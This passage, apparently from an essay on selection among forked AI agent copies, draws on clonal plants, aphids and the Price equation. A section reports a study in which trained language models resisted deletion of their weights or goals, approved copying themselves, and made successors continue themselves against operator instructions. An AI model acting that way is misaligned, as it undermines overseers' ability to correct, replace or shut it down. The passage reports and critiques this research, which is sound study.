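The forks in this example each receive the whole memory. *The Ann Arbor Architecture for Agent-Oriented Programming* (Dong, 2025) proposes another method, "reproduction by split". An agent's memory in this design is a journal of every message it has sent or received. A long journal makes the model slower and more expensive to run, and makes important details harder to find. An agent can shorten its journal by deleting or summarising messages. If that no longer works well, it can divide the journal among several descendants, which then specialise. Duplicating the whole journal, which Dong calls cloning, is a special case of splitting.

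Suppose the parent's journal has 600 messages about payments and 400 about search. Duplicating the journal gives both descendants all 1,000 messages, and they behave alike until their experiences diverge. Dividing it by subject gives one descendant the payments messages and the other the search messages, so they differ from the start. Each should resemble the parent on its own subject and do worse than the parent on the other. A test that covers only payments would suggest that only one descendant had inherited the parent's abilities.

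Ramets don't divide their genome like this, because every cell keeps a full set of genes. The nearest parallel is a mosaic shoot whose daughter shoots start from different cells, so that one inherits a mutation and another doesn't. In eelgrass this sorting is largely random. An agent, however, could group its messages by subject before dividing them, so two descendants could become specialists in a single step. Dong thinks this kind of reproduction could support evolution among agents, but the design doesn't establish whether specialists would do better than agents with the whole journal.

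### Experiments on memory and behaviour

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes the closest experiment to the example of A and B. The researchers ran a simulated society of fifty agents with memories ten times, and found that both an agent's persona (a description of its character) and its accumulated memory affected how it behaved. They then swapped the memories and conversations of two agents and restarted the simulation. The agents' later behaviour followed the swapped material. This is good evidence that stored experience causes differences in behaviour, but the experiment can't separate the effects of long-term memories and recent conversation because it swapped both together.

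How an agent organises its memory also matters. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents that retrieved selected memories with agents that used a cumulative memory. It gave them 20 psychological tasks and measured how far their choices departed from a statistical model of human choices. People score about 0 on this scale and random choices about 0.30. The agents scored between 0.14 and 0.24.

| Model | Increase in distance from human choices with retrieval | Confidence interval |
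|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.094 | 0.051 to 0.136 |
| Qwen | 0.051 | 0.013 to 0.088 |

For DeepSeek, the difference is nearly a third of the distance between people and random choice. The amount of text doesn't fully explain it, because retrieval also scored 0.048 higher for DeepSeek and 0.038 higher for Qwen than a design that used the same amount of prompt space. Two forks that begin with the same records could therefore come to differ if one changes how it looks them up.

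A single bad note can have a large effect. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compares helpful memories with memories that conflict with what the agent would otherwise do. On tasks where the model had only a weak preference, agents adopted the conflicting advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often than the helpful advice, partly because the helpful advice often recommended what the model would have done anyway. When the conflicting memory remained available throughout, Qwen models that had left their usual course later returned to it only about 13% of the time, compared with about 31% for Gemma-4 models. The same inherited mistake could thus be much harder for one weights clone to recover from than for another.

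Having a memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from it. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested trading agents built on five models, each with and without persistent memory. With memory, all five had smaller worst losses, and four also had smaller falls from their peak value and shorter losing streaks. But the models used the same memory system very differently. One stored only a single memory, which received the highest quality score of all. Copies that do different work may therefore stay alike if they fail to write useful notes, find them again or act on them.

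Memory may also preserve a change after its original cause has gone. In a pilot experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself, let the agent accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the old description. The agent's answers stayed almost as far from its original ones as they had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, and notes inherited by a fork might do the same. The pilot can't establish this because it didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memory together.

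### Measuring inheritance between forks

An investigator has to observe each copy more than once to tell a lasting difference from chance. Menon defines an agent's "behavioural signature" as the probability of each possible response to a given input. If two copies each check results by hand 80% of the time, their signatures are the same for this habit, but there is still a 32% chance that a single observation of each will show one checking and the other not.

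One useful measurement is the share of variation in behaviour that lies between copies of the same clone. The investigator gives every copy the same task many times, starting each run from the copy's saved memory and discarding anything it writes during the test. If *V_b* is the variance between copies and *V_w* is the variance between runs of one copy, then

share between copies = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

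A share near 0 means the copies are interchangeable for this behaviour, while a share near 1 means each copy behaves consistently and differently from the others.

The table extends the example to four copies of one clone and shows how many test files each runs before it declares a task finished. Each figure in the second column is an average of ten runs. The third column gives the average for each copy's forks after they have worked separately for a week.

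| Copy | Test files run by the copy | Test files run by its forks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 11 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The variance of the four averages in the second column is 13.3. If the variance between runs of one copy is 10, an average of ten runs still contains a variance of 1 from chance, so the investigator subtracts 1 and gets 12.3 for *V_b*. The share between copies is 12.3 / 22.3, or about 55%. If the investigator had tested A on payments and B on search, part of that figure would have come from differences between the tasks. Using the same task for every copy prevents this.

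If the test includes several clones, there is also variance between clones. For example, if the variance is 20 between clones, 12 between copies of the same clone and 8 between runs, then 30% of the total variance is between copies of the same clone, which a count of clones would not show.

This share shows how much copies differ, but says nothing about whether their forks inherit the differences. For that, the investigator can plot each fork's behaviour against its parent's and fit a straight line, a method that biologists have long used to study inheritance. The slope of the line is

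b = Cov(parent, fork) / Var(parent)

where the top part measures how far parents and forks vary together. A slope of 1 means that forks keep the whole of their parents' difference from the average, and a slope of 0 means that they keep none of it. In the table the slope is 0.7. A runs four more test files than the average copy, so the line predicts that its forks will run 2.8 more than the average fork.

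Chance affects this measurement too, because noise in the parents' scores flattens the line. Correcting for the noise that remains after averaging ten runs raises the slope from 0.7 to about 0.76. If the investigator had run each parent only once, the expected slope would have been about 0.42, and inheritance would have looked much weaker than it was.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Immediately after an exact fork, the true slope should be 1 because parent and fork have the same weights and memory, so measuring it would confirm only that the software had copied the files. The slope is more informative later, once the forks have had time to add, rewrite and delete notes, unless an operator has reset every copy to one saved memory in the meantime.

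Forks can appear to inherit a habit that they actually learned by doing the same work as their parent. If A's forks stay on payments and B's stay on search, each group may relearn its parent's habit from the same experience, even without any notes. An investigator can guard against this by assigning the forks to tasks at random. Botanists similarly grow cuttings from different sites side by side, so that differences in soil aren't mistaken for differences in genes.

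Two further comparisons would show whether the notes are responsible. The investigator could clear the memories of some forks, a kind of comparison the *Layered Mutability* pilot lacked, and swap the notes of others, much as the researchers did in the society of fifty agents. If the notes carry the habit, forks with cleared memories should lose it, and forks with B's notes should behave like B, whichever agent they were copied from.

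An experiment can show that stored memory changes behaviour without showing how long the change lasts over successive forks. If every generation kept 70% of the difference, only 17% would remain after five generations. But the difference might shrink only once, when the first forks begin new work, and then stay level because later forks leave the surviving notes alone. The investigator can distinguish these cases by comparing forks of forks with the original copies. Hintze's small models passed mutations down through many generations, but the mutations were in a training program rather than in notes, so that experiment can't show how long a line of forked agents would keep a note.

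## What keeps the copies of a clone from competing

Copies may have different habits, recorded in notes that their forks inherit, without either habit becoming more common. Suppose the operator forks A, which checks results by hand, as often as B, which runs only a few tests, and never deletes a copy of either kind. Each habit then stays in half the clone. If the operator starts forking the faster copies more often, B's habit becomes more common because the difference in notes now affects fitness.

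Clarke builds her account of individuality on this distinction. Selection can act among the parts of an organism only if the parts meet Lewontin's three conditions. Biologists can count pigs and ignore pig cells because several features of pigs keep the cells from meeting all three. Clarke thinks it doesn't matter which feature does this, or whether plants have the same one. Anything that stops the parts from evolving separately helps make the whole an individual, to a greater or lesser degree.

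Clarke looks mostly at genetic differences and says little about other kinds of inheritance in plants. Copies that share weights have no equivalent of genetic differences, so applying her test to agents means asking what happens to their notes.

### Restarting from one cell or one memory

The bodies of a pig's parents contain many slightly different genomes, but all the pig's own cells descend from one fertilised egg and so start with the same genome. A strawberry runner contains many cells, and can carry several of the parent's genomes into the new plant. Clarke explains that every fern shoot grows from one cell at its tip, which leaves no rival cells there for selection to act on. Conifer shoots grow from a small pool of cells, and a mutant that divides faster can take over the pool.

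An operator can do something similar by restarting every copy from one saved memory. In the earlier example, copies A, B, C and D ran 14, 6, 12 and 8 test files before declaring a task finished. If the operator stops all four on Friday and restarts them with A's memory, each should run about 14 on Monday. Their behavior will diverge again during the week, but the differences last only until the next restart.

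The effect on selection depends on how the operator chooses the memory that the copies restart from. If every restart uses the same master memory, nothing that any copy learns will last, so the clone can't evolve or accumulate experience. If the operator uses the memory of whichever copy did best that week, that copy's notes replace all the others' in a single step, which is very strong selection even though the copies are identical immediately afterwards.

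A single-cell stage can also increase the differences between individuals while it removes those within them. Suppose a dandelion sets seed without fertilisation, and 30% of the cells that give rise to its seeds have a mutation. About 30% of its seedlings will have the mutation in every cell, and the rest won't have it at all. Similarly, an operator who restarts one team of agents from A's memory and another from B's gets two uniform teams that differ from each other. This leaves little variation within each team for selection to act on, and more between teams.

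### Parts that leave no lasting descendants

A mutant skin cell can outcompete its neighbours, as happens in cancer. But the mutant's descendants normally die with the animal, so Clarke describes their traits as heritable only for a limited time. An infectious facial cancer in Tasmanian devils is an exception, because it spreads from one animal to another. Plants are much less protected from such mutants, since almost any growing shoot may eventually produce seeds or new ramets.

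The closest counterpart in software is a *subagent*, a temporary agent that a main agent starts for one task. Suppose subagents can't write to persistent memory and nobody forks them. Twenty of them might each try a different way of fixing a fault, and the main agent might keep the best fix. If it records nothing about how the winning subagent worked, the next twenty will start from the same instructions as the first twenty.

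Two anecdotes in *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) contrast an agent that can pass on a change with one that can't. The first agent could edit the file that described its character. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of the changes, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". The second, a subagent, read posts by AI agents about how their identities had drifted. It wrote that it would report to the main agent and then end, and that its thoughts would survive only in log files. Jeong uses these anecdotes to introduce a proposed science of diagnosing faults in AI models, and they don't show whether either kind of agent is subject to selection.

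A subagent can also pass on its habits through its report. If the main agent saves a line such as "skip the slow tests" from the report, later copies may follow it. The same can happen if the subagent leaves a comment in the program's files and another agent reads it. To make a subagent as sterile as a skin cell, the operator would have to take away its access to memory and also control what the main agent saves and what the subagent leaves in shared files. Those controls would keep some useful discoveries from being passed on.

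### Sharing that narrows or widens the gap

Parts that depend on a common supply may have little chance to compete. If ramets exchange water and nutrients through their roots, a ramet with a helpful mutation may grow hardly any faster than the rest. Clarke points out that this depends on how the plant divides the supply. In what she calls "egalitarian" sharing, nutrients flow to the ramets that are short of them. In "capitalistic" sharing, the ramets already doing well get more than their share.

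Goldenrods are her example of the second kind. Sister ramets compete for nutrients from their parent, and the large ones do better than the small ones. An example with invented figures shows the difference. Two ramets weigh 6 and 4 grams, and their parent can supply 5 grams of growth. If the larger ramet gets 1.5 grams and the smaller one 3.5, both end up at 7.5 grams. If the larger gets 4 and the smaller 1, they end up at 10 and 5. The genet weighs the same in both cases, but the larger ramet's advantage disappears in the first and grows in the second.

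Plant ecologists have suggested why some clonal plants support their weak ramets and others don't. In a stable, crowded place, supporting weak ramets can keep other plants from taking their ground. Where good soil is patchy, a genet may waste less by letting the ramets in poor patches starve.

Supporting weak ramets can also harm a genet over time. *The quantitative assessment of the benefits of physiological integration in clonal plants* (Chesson and Peterson, 2002) used mathematical models to measure what a genet gains from connections between its ramets. It compared the genet's growth rate where conditions vary from place to place with its growth rate where they are uniform. When one site was simply good and the other simply poor, a connection could become harmful instead of beneficial. An invented example shows how this can happen, using a simpler comparison between connected and separate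 halves. A genet has two equal halves, one on good soil, where it doubles every season if left alone, and one on poor soil, where it doesn't grow. If the halves stay connected, each grows by 60% a season. The connected genet is larger than the two separate halves combined after two seasons, but smaller after three.

| Seasons | Total size if separate | Total size if connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
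| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 33 | 21 |

The connection helps for two seasons. After that, the half on good soil would have grown so much by itself that it loses more from being slowed by the connection than the other half gains. Chesson and Peterson add that this needn't happen when each site supplies something the other lacks, for example if one has more water and the other more light.

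Agents can share notes or computing time, and the two have different effects. Sharing notes tends to even out success, because a struggling copy can use what a successful one has discovered. It also makes the copies more alike.

Computing time is more like water or nutrients, because an hour one copy uses is no longer available to the others. An operator who divides the hours equally limits how far any copy can pull ahead. An operator who gives more hours to the copies that finish the most tasks is allocating time as a goldenrod allocates resources among its ramets. A copy that happened to get easy tasks in the first week would then have more time in the second and might finish more tasks again. This would affect its fitness only if the operator also forked or kept copies according to how many tasks they finished, in which case its notes could spread because of early luck.

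Agents that share a budget may not all belong to one clone. Clarke cites a study of an aspen site where root grafts connected stems of different genets as often as stems of the same genet. Similarly, a company may pay for agents from several clones out of one account, while other copies from those clones work for its competitors. Sharing a budget could then restrain competition among the company's agents without affecting competition within each clone as a whole.

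Even a fight may move resources around a clone. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, watched aphids on bamboo leaves in Taiwan butt each other over feeding sites. An aphid that takes over a site can reach the sap within minutes, whereas making a new site takes 20 minutes to several hours. The researchers recorded 111 duels and tested the DNA of both aphids in 75, of which 56% were between members of the same clone. Relatedness did not affect which aphid an attacker chose, how long the duel lasted or who won. When the two differed in age, the older and larger aphid won 83% of the time.

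Uematsu and colleagues suggest that the young aphids yield because an older relative is closer to reproducing and will make better use of the site. The duels last about three minutes and cause no visible injury, which fits this idea. But larger animals would also tend to win an ordinary fight, so the results don't rule out simple competition.

### Aphid soldiers and their limits

In 1977, the year Janzen described an aphid clone as one scattered insect, the biologist Shigeyuki Aoki reported that one aphid species has sterile soldiers. Soldiers are young aphids that attack predators by stabbing them with their mouthparts or squeezing them with their legs. *The Evolution of Soldiers in Aphids* (Stern and Foster, 1996) explains that some soldiers never moult to the next stage and so can't reproduce, while others can grow up and breed if they survive.

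Soldiers also clean. Many live in galls, hollow swellings that the plant forms around the aphids, and they normally coat the colony's sugary waste in wax and roll it out. *Aphids with Attitude*, an article in Science News, describes an experiment in which researchers turned galls upside down so that the waste could not drain out, and the colonies drowned. In one species, according to *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system*, young soldiers mostly clean. As they age, they gradually move down to the openings, where predators get in, and there they mostly fight.

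If fitness is counted per aphid, a sterile soldier has a fitness of zero, while her sister may have many daughters. This difference doesn't mean that selection is removing soldiers, because the sister has the same genes and her descendants can include more soldiers. Stern and Foster quote a textbook that compares soldiers to nose cells, which don't make eggs or sperm either. They calculate costs and benefits for the clone, and expect selection to favour soldiers if the clone gains more from their defence than it loses by producing them.

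A similar division of labour among agents could make fitness per copy misleading. Suppose ten copies have the same notes, and the operator uses two of them to test risky software and then deletes those two. The notes are as common among the remaining eight as they were among the ten. The deletions are not evidence against the notes, because the operator could have given the dangerous job to any of the copies. However, the operator assigned these roles, whereas aphid soldiers evolved, so the division of labour is not evidence that selection has acted on clones of agents.

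Genetic identity alone does not seem to be enough to produce soldiers in aphids. *Patrolling and Cleaning* puts the number of social species at about 80 out of more than 5,100. Soldiers may be rare partly because most aphids have no home worth defending. Science News reports that soldiers had turned up only in species that live in galls at some stage of life. Among three related European species, the one that spends only a short time in its gall has no soldiers, and the one with the longest-lasting gall has the most aggressive soldiers.

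Stern and Foster emphasise another difficulty, which is that aphids can walk. Aphids from different clones can therefore mix much more easily than cells from different bodies, and a soldier may end up protecting strangers. Some parasitic wasps are better protected against mixing. One wasp egg divides into thousands of embryos inside another insect, whose skin helps to keep other clones out. Some of the embryos become larvae with large jaws that attack intruders.

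If a share *m* of the aphids in a colony are outsiders, and soldiers protect everyone equally, producing a soldier pays when

(1 − m)b > c

where *b* is the number of aphids the soldier saves and *c* is the number her clone gives up by producing her. With no outsiders, a soldier who costs her clone three aphids has to save more than three. If 40% are outsiders, she has to save more than five, because only three of every five belong to her clone.

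Patrick Abbot, Nancy Moran and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the clones in galls of a North American aphid species that lives on cottonwood trees. Typically, about 40% of the daughters in a gall had come from elsewhere, Science News reports. When the researchers put in harmless fruit-fly larvae to imitate an attack, aphids from the gall's own clone were more likely to defend it than the newcomers were.

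This is good evidence that the newcomers benefited from the defence without contributing equally. It doesn't show that they can recognise their relatives, because an aphid might be less willing to fight after moving to a new gall. The duelling aphids showed no sign of telling relatives from strangers.

Agents could freeload in a similar way if several clones used one memory store. Copies from one clone might read notes that copies from other clones had spent hours producing, and record nothing themselves. The aphid example doesn't establish whether agents would do this, but it shows why an operator should check which clones use a shared resource before assuming it benefits only one.

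### Training models to identify with their copies

A language model can answer questions about whether another copy is itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether training a model to give particular answers also changes its choices. They defined five *self-conceptions*, or accounts of what a model means by "I".

| Self-conception | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
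|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained parameters | When no copy of them exists |
| Instance | One running process and its context | When that process ends, even if someone saves the context |
| Family | The whole line of related models | When the line has no members left |
| Goal | The objective being pursued | When nothing pursues it |
| Preference | A set of stable preferences | When nothing has them |

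Hao and Ho trained each self-conception separately into five models with publicly available weights, producing 25 trained versions. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and what would count as the same individual. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They could teach a model that it was its weights, for example, but not that it should protect them.

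They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose. One question was whether a separately running deployment with the same weights, memories, goals and preferences was "you, or a different individual". In a second, they asked the model to approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to that identical deployment, or to an unrelated one. In a third, they asked it to approve making an extra copy of itself, or of an unrelated deployment, that would not benefit the task. The table gives the average percentages across the five models, and "Base" means the models before this training.

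| Version | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated one | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 |
| Preference | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 |
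| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 |

The first column mostly shows that the training worked. A model that has learned to count anything with its weights as itself, wherever it runs, only has to apply that definition. The figure for family-trained models is low partly because of wording, since they often answered that both deployments belonged to one larger self.

The answers about replacement are more informative because the training never mentioned approving a shutdown. The averages for identical deployments combine very different results from individual models. Weights training raised approval in three models and lowered it in two, in one case from 83% to 59%. But all 20 versions with a weights, family, goal or preference self-conception approved replacement by an identical deployment more often than by an unrelated one. The base models showed no such pattern.

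The evidence on copying is weaker. Training also made the models more willing to copy unrelated deployments, so part of the increase doesn't come from recognising a copy as oneself. Gemma, one of the five models, moved in the opposite direction from the rest, approving copying itself in 69% of answers before training and 9% after weights training. Without Gemma, the averages would be about 2% for the base models and 64% for the weights-trained ones. Another base model, gpt-oss, refused to decide in 28 of its 32 answers, and Hao and Ho counted those refusals as not approving.

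Hao and Ho also asked the models about changes that would permanently end one thing, such as their weights or their goal. They report that each trained version rejected the loss of whatever it identified with 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the base models did. The rates they list for each model don't support figures that large. Weights-trained models rejected the deletion of their weights in 71% of answers on average, against 53% for the base models, a rise of 18 points rather than the reported 45. Preference-trained models were slightly less likely than the base models to reject a change of preferences. The reported figures are close to the differences between each version and the *other* trained versions, so this part of the experiment supports the claim that the self-conceptions have different effects better than it supports the claim that they all increase resistance.

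The last set of questions asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of answers, base models chose a successor that would take its instructions from the operator. Versions trained on family, goal or preference chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. In the scenario, the model was told that the decision was its own, although Hao and Ho describe this choice as going against the operator's instructions. When the models could adjust the successor's training material, all five kinds of trained version gave extra weight to their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of answers.

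In all these results, the models chose among set options in imagined situations. No model shut anything down, copied itself or built a successor. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, with one random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary across training runs. They also don't know whether the effects would survive further training.

### Identifying with a clone and being selected as one

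Selection can act on copies even if they don't resist being replaced by one another. Suppose A and B run on the same weights, and each would approve being replaced by the other because the weights would survive. The operator prefers the way B works, so it deletes A and forks B. If the operator keeps doing this, copies carrying B's notes will fill the clone, and the copies' willingness to be replaced will have made it easier for B's lineage to displace A's.

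The model's answer about "me" may also refer to a different group than the one an observer is studying. If the model defines itself by its weights, "me" includes every copy that uses those weights, even copies with separately founded memories. If it defines itself by its goal, "me" could include agents from another company that share no founding event with it. Training a model to use either definition doesn't change which agent came from which.

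A self-conception stored in the weights also cannot give one copy an inherited advantage over another copy with the same weights, since both have it. It could give one clone an advantage over another with different weights. If companies asked their models for permission before copying them, models that usually agreed might multiply faster than models that usually refused. Clones would be units of selection only if there were several of them and inherited differences between them affected which ones lasted or founded new clones.

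Aphid clones can meet these conditions without any aphid knowing what a clone is. Hao and Ho's experiment doesn't test whether clones of agents can do the same. A researcher could begin to test this by running several clones with different self-conceptions, choosing which copies to make based on the models' answers, and recording over many rounds which clones survived and which founded new ones.

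## Calculating selection within and between clones

An experiment like that would show which copies multiplied inside each clone and which clones grew or died out. In 1970 George Price published an equation that can combine these two sets of results. It calculates the change in the average value of a trait, and can divide that change into a part that arises within groups and a part that arises between them.

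### The Price equation

The average of a trait can change because units with more of the trait leave more descendants than the rest, or fewer. It can also change because descendants differ from their parents. The equation adds the two effects:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is a unit's value for the trait and *w* is its fitness, which for a copy of an agent means survival plus new forks. A bar marks an average over all the units, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one count to the next. Cov(w, z), the *covariance*, is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive if units with high values of the trait tend to have high fitness. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a unit and its descendants, and E means the average over all the units. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the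 first term selection and the second transmission.

In the proof, a unit leaves *w* descendants, whose average trait is z + Δz, so the new population average is E(w(z + Δz)) divided by w̄. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). The first two terms are, by definition, the covariance of *w* and z.

Nothing in this proof depends on biology, so the equation applies to any units whose descendants can be traced. Critics think it is too general to be useful. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it a tautology that fools people into thinking they have built a model. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he had used himself, but points out that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more revealing form. Other critics compare the equation to a footballer's advice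 to score one more goal than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that this is the aim.

Both sides agree that the equation alone predicts nothing. It also can't show whether copies or clones are the right units, because it holds for both. But it can show what each count includes and leaves out.

If the units belong to groups, the selection term splits in two. For clones of equal size,

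Cov(w, z) = mean within-clone covariance + Cov(W, Z)

where *W* and *Z* are a clone's average fitness and average trait. If the clones differ in size, each counts in proportion to its number of copies. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) shows that the same step can be repeated for groups within groups, so a researcher could separate copies within memory clones from memory clones within weights clones.

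### Two clones with a shared budget

In an invented example, an operator runs two clones, X and Y, with ten copies each. The copies of each clone draw on a common budget of computing time. Their notes lead some copies to share it and others to hoard it. Forks inherit the habit exactly, so the transmission term is zero.

| | Clone X | Clone Y | Both clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 8 | 2 | 10 |
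| Hoarders at the start | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Copies that each sharer becomes | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 on average |
| Copies that each hoarder becomes | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 on average |
| Sharers at the end | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Hoarders at the end | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Hoarders as a share of copies, start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Hoarders as a share of copies, end | 23.8% | 88.9% | 43.3% |

Hoarders become more common within each clone but less common overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. It happens because clone X, which is mostly sharers, more than doubles in size while clone Y shrinks.

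To apply the equation, let *z* be 1 for a hoarder and 0 for a sharer.

1. In clone X, the average of *w* times *z* is 0.5, because two of the ten copies have a value of 2.5 and the rest have zero. The average fitness is 2.1 and the average trait is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.5 − (2.1 × 0.2) = 0.08.
2. In clone Y, it is 0.8 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.08. The mean within-clone covariance is therefore +0.08.
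3. Between the clones, the average of *W* times *Z* is 0.57. Subtracting the overall averages multiplied together, 1.5 × 0.5, gives −0.18.
4. The sum is −0.10. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives −0.067, which is the fall from 50% to 43.3%.

Microbes can produce the same pattern. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes a model in which several groups start with different proportions of two strains. One strain's share falls within every group, but the groups that began with more of it grow larger, so its share of the combined population rises. Biologists have studied this effect in the laboratory with engineered microbes.

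The closest evidence from AI systems involves different models, not copies of one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group had to contribute enough money to reach a target or risk a loss. When the researchers treated one small group as the whole population, selection favoured the model that gave least, because it kept more money than its neighbours. At a risk of 0.9, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% when the researchers chose a model at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk. This result changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models. The experiment supports the idea that a habit can help an agent against its neighbours while harming the group, but it doesn't show that forked agents would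 develop such habits.

One round of selection is also a poor guide to later rounds. Frank notes that the equation in its general form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. Suppose every type in the table keeps the same fitness and the clones stay separate. Hoarders fall to about 38% of all copies after three rounds, then recover to more than half after seven. By then clone Y is too small to matter, and the hoarders in clone X are still growing faster than any other group.

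### What each count misses

Clarke (2012) uses the equation to show that botanists make one kind of mistake when they count only genets and another when they count only ramets.

A genet counter who studied X and Y would record that X has 20% hoarders and grows by a factor of 2.1, while Y has 80% and shrinks to 0.9 of its size. If each clone kept its original proportions, hoarders would make up 38% of the copies at the end, but the true figure is 43.3%.

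The mistake is to assume that a clone passes on its composition unchanged. If the clones are the units, their averages change from 0.2 to 0.238 and from 0.8 to 0.889, and these changes belong in the transmission term, which comes to exactly +0.08. The equation then counts selection among copies as imperfect inheritance by clones. Someone who counts fitness by genet would get the right answer by measuring that change, but Clarke argues that botanists who assume a genet is uniform have no reason to measure it.

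Ignoring selection within clones exaggerates the overall change here because it opposes selection between them. When both act in the same direction, ignoring selection within clones usually makes the change look too small. In her chapter on multilevel selection, Clarke argues that competition among the parts of a plant can benefit the whole plant. Something similar could happen among agents. If a faulty note made both the copy that followed it and its whole clone less useful, deleting the worst copies would improve the clone.

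Variation within a plant can mislead someone who counts fitness per genet, even without selection. Clarke imagines a tree in which only some branches carry a mutation. A botanist who samples one of those branches and assumes the rest are the same will expect about half the tree's seeds to inherit the mutation. But if only 40% of the seeds come from branches that carry it, only about 20% will inherit it. Testing a single copy and treating it as typical of its clone risks the same error.

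Counting ramets gives a better prediction. Over all 20 copies, hoarders become 1.3 copies on average and sharers become 1.7, which correctly predicts the hoarders' share of 43.3%. But these averages don't explain why sharers do better overall when each hoarder does better than the sharers beside it. Clarke describes the same puzzle in plants joined at the root. A mutant that takes nutrients from the common stock without adding any outgrows its neighbours, but it may become rarer because groups with many such mutants do badly.

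The groups that explain the total may not be genets. Suppose X and Y are budgets but not clones, and the 20 copies, with the same fitness as before, come from two memory clones spread evenly across them. Each clone has four sharers and one hoarder on budget X, and one sharer and four hoarders on budget Y. Grouping the copies by budget still gives +0.08 within groups and −0.18 between them, but grouping them by clone gives −0.10 within clones and zero between them. The between-clone term is zero because both clones have the same mix of copies and the same average fitness. The budgets differ in average fitness because hoarders harm the copies that share their budget, whichever clone those copies belong to.

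### Why the calculation doesn't settle causes

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the two-level equation to companies and the governance of AI because the equation depends only on covariances and requires no assumptions about causes. The drawback is that a between-clone term can appear even if no copy affects any other.

Suppose that fast copies always become two and slow copies always stay as one, whichever clone they belong to. One clone has eight fast copies and two slow ones, and the other has two fast and eight slow. With *z* = 1 for fast copies and 0 for slow ones, the equation gives +0.16 within clones and +0.09 between them. The between-clone figure arises only because one clone contains more fast copies, and each copy would reproduce just as well alone.

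A method called *contextual analysis* handles this case better. It estimates how much a unit's fitness depends on its own trait and how much on the average trait of its group. In the example with sharers and hoarders, the following formula fits every copy exactly:

w = 2.5 + 0.5z − 2.5Z

Hoarding raises a copy's fitness by 0.5, but each additional hoarder in a clone of ten lowers every member's fitness by 0.25. Contextual analysis therefore attributes +0.125 to a copy's own hoarding and −0.225 to the number of hoarders in its clone. The total is again −0.10, which the Price equation divides into +0.08 within clones and −0.18 between them. For the fast and slow copies, contextual analysis attributes no selection to the makeup of the clone.

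The outcome is also sensitive to how copies are sorted. If the formula holds for other mixtures, and clone X has seven sharers and three hoarders while Y has the reverse, hoarders rise from 50% to 51.7% instead of falling. Hoarding does as much harm as before, but more of that harm falls on sharers.

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) traces the disagreement between the methods to different assumptions about causes. The Price equation treats an individual's advantage as success relative to the rest of its group. Contextual analysis treats it as a fixed effect that the individual would have in any group. The paper concludes that neither is always right and that researchers must intervene in the system to find out which fits. For example, an operator could give a hoarder and a sharer separate budgets. If the hoarder still did better, its advantage wouldn't depend on competing with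 neighbours, which would favour contextual analysis.

Gardner defends the Price equation on this point. Contextual analysis still treats the individual as the unit and explains the individual's own fitness, so he doesn't think it measures group selection in the traditional sense. This dispute is partly about what to call group selection. An operator who wants to change the outcome needs to know what would happen if copies moved to another budget, and only an experiment can show that.

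### Limits on numbers

The two counts also diverge when something limits how many units there can be. Pedersen and Tuomi (1995), in *Hierarchical Selection and Fitness in Modular and Clonal Organisms*, compared ways of measuring fitness in plants made of repeated parts. The growth rate was the same for parts, ramets and clones in two examples where crowding had no effect on growth, but the rates differed in a third example where it did. The right level then depended on how crowding acted, and they concluded that no level can be chosen as the correct one in advance.

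After one round, clone X has 21 copies and clone Y has 9. Suppose the operator caps the total at 20 agents because it can't afford more.

| Rule for returning to 20 copies | Copies of X | Copies of Y | Hoarders overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete copies at random from the whole population | 14 | 6 | 43.3% |
| Return each clone to ten copies, keeping its proportions | 10 | 10 | 56.3% |

These are averages, since the operator can't keep a fraction of a copy. Under the first rule, clone X keeps what it gained by sharing. Under the second, it loses that gain, so only competition within clones affects the result and hoarders become more common. The copies and their habits are the same in both cases. A company that gives each of its teams a fixed number of agents may therefore favour hoarding without meaning to.

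Pedersen and Tuomi also expect a whole clone's traits to have little effect on fitness once its parts are separate, and more if the parts stay connected. They warn that fitness may differ at one level while the cause acts at another. The two budgets are an example, since sorting the copies by clone makes all the differences appear to lie within clones.

### Following ramets and genets in the field

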